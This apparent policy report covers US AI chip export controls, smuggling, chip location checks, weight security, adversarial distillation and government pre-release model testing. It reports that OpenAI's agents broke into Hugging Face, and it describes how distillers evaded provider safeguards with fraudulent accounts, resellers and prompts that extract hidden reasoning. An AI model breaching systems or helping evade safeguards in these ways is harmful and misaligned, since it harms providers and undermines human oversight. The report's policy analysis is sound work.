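On 7 October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first broad controls, which restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The controls covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of links between chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower links. BIS stopped those sales in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed test. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has limited processing power but fast memory that suits it to running trained models.

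The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, in its last week. The rule would have set up worldwide licensing, with exemptions for close allies and small orders, and controlled exports of some model weights. Nvidia called it "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement. But the old text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies could not be sure which parts still mattered.

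US policy on chip sales to China changed several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, which stopped sales, and in July it said it would grant licences. In December Trump allowed sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. A formal rule in January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China* lists the rule's conditions: an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, China may receive no more than half the number that American customers buy, and buyers may not use them for military purposes.

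Licence data is normally confidential, but the 2018 Act allows Congress to release it in some circumstances. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, did so on 19 November 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) reported that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. The Pentagon lists all four companies as linked to China's military, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips.

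Few of these chips seem to have arrived. None had shipped by May, and in July a Commerce official told the committee that deliveries had begun but were very few, as Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* noted. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China. The approvals are therefore good evidence of how leniently BIS reviewed applications in those months, but weak evidence of how much computing power China gained.

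The replacement for the Diffusion Rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the old rule and requires a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere, that gives companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo a significant volume of computing power. The limit is a combined TPP of 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s, which agrees with the score given above. A Blackwell chip scores about 36,000, so the company in Johor could rent roughly 330 of its 2,000 chips to Chinese customers before it needed a licence.

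BIS also added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries that need licences for advanced chips regardless of the buyer. This raises the number of such countries from about 40 to about 45, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The United Arab Emirates needs licences for most purchases, but with a presumption of approval. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Services that only recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

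It is doubtful whether BIS has the power to do all of this. The 2018 Act covers exports of goods, software and technology, but renting out a chip is a service. BIS gets round this by classing a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a "transfer" of the chip within the foreign country. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier urged Congress to pass a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. BIS has a stronger legal case for requiring licences from sellers, who do export chips, than from foreign operators who want to keep serving customers with chips they already own.

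BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. WilmerHale reads it as a sign that departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

### Licences in return for a share of sales

In August 2025, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 chips sold in China, and its competitor AMD agreed to the same share for the chips it was allowed to sell there. Trump raised the share to 25% for Nvidia's H200.

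The 2018 Act forbids BIS to charge a fee in connection with a licence application. The Constitution also says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In 1998 the Supreme Court applied this ban to a harbour charge that exporters paid as a percentage of their cargo's value. The government had called the charge a fee for services, but the court said that the value of a cargo is a poor measure of the services a ship uses. A charge set as a percentage of chip revenue has the same flaw.

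The companies' consent is a weak argument that the 15% deal was neither a tax nor a fee. They were paying for permission that only the government could give, and an agency cannot use a contract to avoid a statute.

The administration chose a safer method for the H200, a tariff, because the Constitution permits taxes on imports. The chips come from Taiwan, and the January rule requires testing in the United States, so they enter the country as imports before they go to China. Trump put a 25% tariff on them under a 1962 trade law that allows import restrictions for national security. A critic could still argue that a tariff on goods imported only for testing and re-export is in effect an export tax. Only someone harmed by the payment could take that argument to court, and a chipmaker that needs another licence has good reason not to sue.

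A further objection, on policy grounds, is that officials who are supposed to judge only whether a sale endangers the country would know that each refusal cost the Treasury money. At the price of about $27,000 per H200 given by Fox Business, the 879,000 chips would have cost nearly $24 billion, and the government would have collected about $6 billion.

### Smuggling and the capacity to stop it

No one knows how many AI chips are smuggled into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled there in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to infer the number from court cases, press reports and the prices that Chinese dealers advertise. The office of Senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with deals worth more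 than $100 million, according to Mangalorean.com's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

Remote rental may have given Chinese companies more computing power than smuggling did. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimated that Chinese companies could use foreign data centres equivalent to about a million H100s in 2026, and expected this to rise to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, as ServerNews reported. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's entire supply, including rented chips, at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, while the institute estimates it at 4.6 million. ChinaTalk used two independent methods but says its figure is accurate only to within a factor of ten, with smuggling and remote access as the main sources of uncertainty.

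In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The article also reports that a November 2025 indictment described a smuggling route through Thailand and Malaysia. If the March charges are true, one group moved tens of thousands of chips, which makes the lowest estimates of smuggling hard to believe.

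BIS is a small agency for this work. Congress gave it about $191 million for 2025 and about $235 million for 2026. In 2025 it had fewer than 600 employees to handle all dual-use exports, from machine tools to chemicals. Around a dozen of them were export control officers abroad, and one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS would need more inspectors in the region just to visit the data centres that its November rule covers, even without checking their customers.

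Enforcement can be slow, as in the case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a large customer of Nvidia. Commerce agents spent months investigating it on suspicion of smuggling. According to a New York Times report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. It added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List only on 23 November 2026, after the press had reported that US intelligence believed a former Megaspeed executive with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese asset.

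### Location checks

If inspectors cannot visit every data centre, they could check the chips' locations remotely. In the usual design, each chip holds a secret digital key. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. If the server were in Singapore, such a reply would show that the chip was not in mainland China.

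A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it arrive sooner. To fake a location, someone would have to extract the key or use it somewhere other than where the chip is. Disconnecting the chip would also hide its position, but the lack of replies would give an inspector a reason to visit. The method does not address remote rental, because the rented chip is where it should be.

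The chip industry's public and private statements differ on whether tracking chips is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, described mandatory tracking in March 2026 as new, untested and possibly infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, who supports a tracking bill, says Nvidia's staff told him they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment on Foster's account. An announcement by Nvidia on 30 November casts doubt on the claim that tracking is infeasible. The company said that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the location of their processors to US auditors.

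### The bills before Congress

Congress could settle several of these questions within weeks. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported on 4 December that House and Senate leaders had agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for decades. The last committee chairman whose consent they needed had also agreed. The final text was not yet public, and both houses still had to vote on it.

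| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern; restrict their remote access to such chips abroad | Passed a House committee in January; cleared for the defence act |
| Chip Security Act | Require location checks or similar safeguards on exported AI chips | Passed a House committee in March; cleared for the defence act |
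| MATCH Act | Tighten limits on chipmaking equipment for China, including equipment from allied countries | Cleared for the defence act |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend the 2018 Act to computing power rented through the cloud | Passed the House; not law |
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers first claim on advanced chips | Negotiators dropped it from the previous defence act; not law |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their information | Passed the Senate in May and went to the House |

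The AI OVERWATCH Act would take some discretion away from the president. The version that a House committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January set one performance level above which exporters need a licence and a higher one above which sales to countries of concern are illegal. It also let Congress block a licence by joint resolution, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) explained. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed it as a restraint on the president's bargaining power. Mast, its sponsor, compared it to Congress's existing review of arms sales. Lau and colleagues described a November draft that would have made the ban permanent, while Eastland later reported that the ban would last at least 18 months. The H200 is a generation older than Blackwell, so this ban would not by itself stop H200 sales.

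The Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require safeguards and lets it choose among several, including inspections and location signals. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, objects that the committee's version asks only for "periodic" audits, which would let a dishonest operator move incriminating equipment off the site before the inspector came. The objection is sound if Commerce chooses audits alone, but the department could avoid the problem by making them unannounced or by also requiring location signals.

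A separate Remote Access Security Act may become unnecessary if the remote-access language in the AI OVERWATCH Act survives. Until Congress passes a law on remote access, a foreign data centre could plausibly argue that BIS exceeded its authority in November. Bills that have not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Have the controls worked?

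The most detailed recent measurement is of a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. Epoch AI, a research group, used satellite images to measure the site's cooling equipment, calculated how much heat it could remove, and from that estimated the site's electricity use and number of chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the site's capacity in November at about 81,000 H100 equivalents and projects 141,000 by early 2028. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the site's electrical substation and backup generators gave Epoch AI two independent checks on its estimate.

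The comparison covers only two sites, not the rest of each country's computing power, including any that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also cannot show what China would have built without export controls. Still, Epoch AI concludes that China is limited by its supply of chips, which the controls target, and not by electricity.

China's shortage of chips has not led to an equally large gap between its models and American ones. ServerNews reports the Institute for Progress's estimate that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training AI as China, yet the best Chinese models trail the American ones by only six and a half months. The institute attributes the narrow gap partly to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chip controls may do more to limit how many people and AI agents China can serve at once than to stop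 it from building a strong model.

Opponents argue that the controls help China replace American chips, because Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia must buy from Huawei, and their money and complaints help Huawei improve. There are signs that this is happening. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have begun to run popular models and even to train some. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Reuters report that Chinese regulators have told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. It also reports that a Chinese company has started small-scale production of an advanced type of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

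Supporters of the controls reply that Huawei already has more customers than it can supply. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would produce less than half as much as Nvidia. It also calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce before 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* adds that software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them. Beijing also wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. Its preference for domestic chips in state-funded projects suggests that it would keep supporting Huawei even if Washington lifted every restriction.

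The reply is strongest for the next few years, while factories and memory limit what Huawei can make. Those limits depend more on the controls on chipmaking equipment and memory than on the ban on finished chips, so Washington could in principle relax the ban and keep those controls. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 but 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to widen from nearly three times to nine times.

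## How could a government stop model weights from being stolen, copied or spread?

Chip controls limit who can train and run a powerful model, but they don't stop a finished model's capabilities from spreading. A thief can copy the weights, a competitor can train its own model on a better model's answers (distillation), or the developer can publish the weights. US agencies have strong powers to prosecute thieves, uncertain powers against distillation, and very little power over weights that are already public.

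### Theft

The weights of a large model fit on a few hard drives. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. If the machines that hold it can send out at most one megabyte per second, a hacker would need more than 11 days to copy it, which gives security staff time to notice. This limit doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a drive, so a developer also has to restrict which people and machines can reach the weights.

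*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, is the usual standard for judging how well a developer protects its weights. It lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker the developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
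| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state, routine operation | A hundred people, one year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state, top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

At level 3, a developer keeps the weights on a few closely watched systems, screens staff for insider threats, and pays outsiders to try to break in. Level 5 calls for isolated networks, hardware that experts have checked for tampering, and help from national security agencies. Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls in May 2025, including limits on outgoing data, and aimed them mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state.

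Hendrycks and colleagues also aim for roughly level 3. They object that security strong enough to stop a superpower could take years to build and would mean losing foreign talent and moving the remaining staff to an isolated site. It would also alarm rivals and make sabotage more likely. They consider public release of the weights worse than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are far more likely than a state to make a bioweapon.

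This reasoning is sound for bioweapons but weaker for the race between states. A rival that steals the best weights could use them to begin an intelligence recursion, or could lose them to criminals. RAND's levels are also based on how many people and how much money an attacker has, but AI agents now do some of a skilled hacker's work. A terrorist group with a million dollars may soon be able to mount an attack that once required a state's resources, so a developer that wants to keep out terrorists will need stronger defences than it did in 2024.

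No security agency can simply order a private developer to reach level 3. The NSA sets binding rules for the government's most sensitive systems, but can only offer companies advice and intelligence about foreign hackers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, can give orders to civilian federal agencies and offers companies free help. A 2022 law requires CISA to make operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours, but whether this covers an AI developer depends on how CISA defines those operators. Agencies can also write security terms into their contracts, but those terms bind only developers that want the government's business.

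Hendrycks and colleagues would require penetration tests, in which hired hackers attack a company's systems, and change employment law so that developers could investigate job applicants more thoroughly. Congress would have to act on both. Without new legislation, the government could share more of what it knows about hackers' methods with developers, as it does with electricity companies. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a centre under Homeland Security to share such information. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that developers announce that they have hidden backdoors in their weights, whether or not they have, so that a thief could not trust a stolen model.

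The FBI can warn a developer about a suspected spy and investigate thefts. Stealing trade secrets for a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison. But prosecution usually comes after the theft. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, spent about a year copying more than a thousand confidential files on the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account before Google noticed. Prosecutors charged Ding in 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

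### Distillation and the September advisory

Distillation requires only access to the stronger model's answers, not a break-in. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a typical project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples to train a model made by Alibaba. This method transfers selected skills but doesn't reproduce everything the stronger model can do.

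AI companies routinely distil their own models, or other companies' models with permission. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, distinguishes this from "adversarial" distillation. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of adversarial distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

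According to the joint advisory, the companies allegedly avoided detection by opening fraudulent accounts, sending requests through resellers that removed identifying data, and switching routes automatically when a provider blocked one. Some prompts asked a model to narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which can expose reasoning that the provider meant to hide. The agencies also said that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training costs left out the cost of the data it obtained this way. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* pointed out that the agencies were more cautious about Beijing's role and said only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

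A Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations an attack on China's AI development. Khaleej Times reported that at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but had made no firm commitments. Beijing encourages distillation to put cheap AI into factories, though its published policies do not tell companies to distil American models. American developers have trouble presenting themselves as victims because authors and artists are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission.

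### How much does distillation explain?

A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Moonshot has denied that distillation produced the gains in its Kimi K3 model and credits a new design.

The dates give some support to the narrower view. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, Fable 5 came out in June, spent more than two weeks offline under a government order, and returned on 1 July, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Moonshot therefore had less than three weeks of public access to Fable 5, which might be enough to improve a nearly finished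 model but hardly enough to build its basic abilities. Moonshot could have used older models for longer, though, and the advisory lists 18 that it allegedly distilled.

Kyle Chan of Brookings makes a similar distinction in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Distillation helps most with post-training, which refines a model for particular tasks, while pretraining, the longer stage that gives a model its basic abilities, depends on computing power. Chan therefore expects anti-distillation measures to slow the updates between major releases, and limits on overseas computing to delay the major releases.

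Blocking distillation may also delay a flagship model. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards had improved, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That is a single source, and Z.AI still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month.

### What the government could do about it

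Distillation is not illegal in itself. The advisory says the Chinese companies broke the American providers' terms of use (Defense One, 2026), which is normally a matter for a civil lawsuit. An American developer could sue for breach of contract, but it would have to link fraudulent accounts to a company in China and collect the damages there. Copyright offers little help because American courts do not recognise copyright in works without a human author. It is also unclear whether answers that a company sells to millions of customers can be trade secrets.

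Prosecutors could bring charges under the federal computer-crime law against people who used false accounts. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* considers this a better fit than a trade-secrets charge, but notes that indictments against people in China are hard to enforce. It recommends first adding companies to the Entity List, which requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that a company threatens US security or foreign policy. If that failed, the president could declare a national emergency and impose sanctions, first on the individuals and account brokers involved and later on the companies. Full sanctions would freeze a company's assets under US jurisdiction and could penalise foreign data centres that served it.

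The Entity List might achieve little alone, because a listed company can still open a chatbot account under another name. BIS listed Z.AI in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, yet the advisory accuses the company of having extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, by mid-2026.

The US government has also hesitated to use the list. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms by June 2026, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that sanctions and listings for distillation would be "on the table". When BIS listed an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore on 23 November, it cited the risk of chip diversion, not distillation. Alibaba denies diverting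 chips. *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, notes that the company persuaded a judge in October to block some Pentagon restrictions on it. China could respond to broader sanctions by restricting exports of rare earths, which American industry cannot quickly replace.

Developers can act sooner than the government. Anthropic looks for traffic patterns that suggest distillation and closes the accounts involved. But it found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that companies must balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use. The September advisory suggests secretly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. This could spoil the distillers' training data, but a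 wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why.

### Would developers need an antitrust exemption?

A provider that discovers a fraudulent network could warn its competitors. Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a narrow waiver so that developers can work together on safety, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to stop uncertainty about the law from deterring such work. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had tried to add an exemption to the annual defence act.

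Antitrust officials doubt that developers need an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect large companies from new competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 policy statement by the antitrust agencies that properly designed sharing of technical data on cyberthreats was unlikely to be a problem. Lists of fraudulent accounts and suspicious traffic patterns look much like that data. A company that wants more certainty can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. The case for an exemption is stronger if developers want to agree on when to release models or how fast to develop them, which the 2014 statement does not clearly cover.

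### Published weights

Export rules control who may receive something, so the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) exclude published information, such as a journal article or a program on a public website, which anyone can obtain and pass on. A ban on publishing weights might also violate the constitutional right to free speech, though Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

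The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 kept this exclusion. It required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted all open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open one, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them for anyone to download. This control on weights ended with the rest of the rule in November 2026.

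BIS could narrow the exclusion by changing its regulations. Since 2020, for example, the EAR have covered files for 3D-printing guns even when someone posts them online. But a new rule could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication if they target the right chokepoints. Under existing rules, BIS can restrict the chips and large cloud services that run a model, and can forbid Americans to help a foreign weapons programme use it. If a company privately modifies an open model, the new weights are unpublished, so the exclusion does not protect them. A separate article in Just Security explains that a model's answers may also contain controlled technical information, whatever the status of its weights.

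These chokepoints work better against a large foreign company than against a terrorist cell. Many open-weight models run on a single server with eight chips, while the cloud rule of November 2026 applies only at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. To keep a model from terrorists, a government would have to act before the developer published it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models that match expert virologists. China would have to take part because its companies publish many of the strongest open models. According to Thorbecke in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Beijing proposed export controls in autumn 2026 that could let it restrict those models.

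### The case for American open-weight models

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, wants the government to encourage some releases of model weights. Its paper *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. It argues that users who depend on Chinese models take on security risks. In a 2025 test by CAISI, the US government's AI testing office, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used common tricks to defeat safeguards, against 8% for American reference models. OpenAI's open-weight model resisted hijacking at least as well as any DeepSeek model, so openness alone does not explain DeepSeek's poor results.

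Supporters of open weights also argue that defenders need models they control. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face asked leading closed models for help analysing the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests. Its staff finished the analysis with a Chinese open-weight model on their own servers. Nvidia's industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, makes the same general argument, though Nvidia profits when more organisations buy chips to run models themselves. Closed providers could meet part of this need by loosening restrictions for verified security teams.

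The objection to publishing weights is that the developer cannot then repair or withdraw the model. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish the weights. This duty is compatible with opposing a general ban on open-weight models, and Anthropic opposes such a ban, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

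The Manhattan Institute proposes protecting developers from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute admits that few models may be both strong enough to compete with China's and safe enough to publish. The best open Chinese models trail closed ones by only four to seven months on cyber tasks, so an American open model that matched the Chinese ones would add little new cyber risk. This reasoning would not apply to a model that was better at designing pathogens than anything already public.

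The bargain also depends on developers wanting the antitrust protection. If officials are right that existing law already lets developers share information about attacks, developers have little reason to publish valuable models in exchange for that protection.

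## Who tests frontier models before release?

No federal law requires a developer to let anyone outside the company test a frontier model before release. Developers test their own models and let outsiders do so by agreement. Government testing began at CAISI, an office in the Commerce Department. Since June 2026 the NSA has had the more important role, but only in judging how well a model can hack.

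### The Commerce Department's testers

The Biden administration created the office in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and doesn't regulate companies. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The name has since changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Most documents about its work still use the abbreviation CAISI.

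In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests or cover other frontier developers. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported that the Commerce Department then removed the announcement from its website without explanation.

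CAISI tests mainly for cyber and biological risks. In a typical cyber test, evaluators ask a model to find and exploit a flaw in software, and count how often it succeeds. They also try to use prompts to get around the model's safeguards, as they did with DeepSeek's models. But CAISI cannot make a developer hand over a model, fix a fault or postpone a release, and companies can legally end their agreements with it.

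CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. At $250,000 a year per specialist, including overheads, its budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. It also has no permanent head. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned a few months later. The head of NIST now does both jobs. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the office more money.

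CAISI has also stopped publishing reports on its model reviews. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump officials had told it to pause them while they put the new executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause was still in force in November, when two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute unwelcome findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. Both could happen, but outsiders cannot tell whether findings have been altered while CAISI publishes nothing.

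### Executive Order 14409, step by step

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, which led to Executive Order 14409 two months later. Section 3 of the order sets out a procedure for such models.

Officials first build a classified benchmark that tests what a model can do in a cyberattack, and they set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies. The director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials.

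The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, under rules that protect the developer's trade secrets and limit who can use the model. The order counts the 30 days back from the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", not from public release as press accounts often say, so the public may have to wait longer.

The government and the developer choose these partners together. The partners get early access so they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have the same tool. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might need such help.

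Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. This limits only what officials can do under that section, and it did not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls ten days later to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

Each step depends on the developer's consent. If a company never asks for a decision, the order gives the NSA no way to obtain the unreleased model.

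| Body | Designing the benchmark and framework | Deciding whether a model is covered |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury Department | Joint lead | No named role |
| NSA, for the Department of War | Joint lead | Decides |
| CISA, for Homeland Security | Joint lead | Consulted |
| National Cyber Director, for the White House chief of staff | Consulted | Consulted |
| President's science adviser | Consulted | Consulted |
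| Commerce Department, through NIST | Consulted | No named role |

The department that employs the government's specialist AI testers only advises on the design, and the NSA does not have to consult it about a particular model. Even the reference to NIST was a late addition, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The Congressional Research Service found it unclear which organisation should do the technical work of building the benchmark, and with what resources.

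### What is known of the framework

On 3 August 2026 a White House official said the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through the framework with a group of companies that also included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The officials said they would not publish it, and it was still unpublished in November.

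Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the contents of those meetings, citing people briefed on them. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it, and log their access in detail. Officials from several agencies would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

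The framework excludes open-weight models, even though nobody can recall them after release. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies the framework might later include open models.

More details came from a lawsuit. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, but it had to list them. The list, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), shows that the framework is seven pages long and dates from 31 July. It also includes a draft executive order from May, which the government identified as the document that covers the framework's legal authority.

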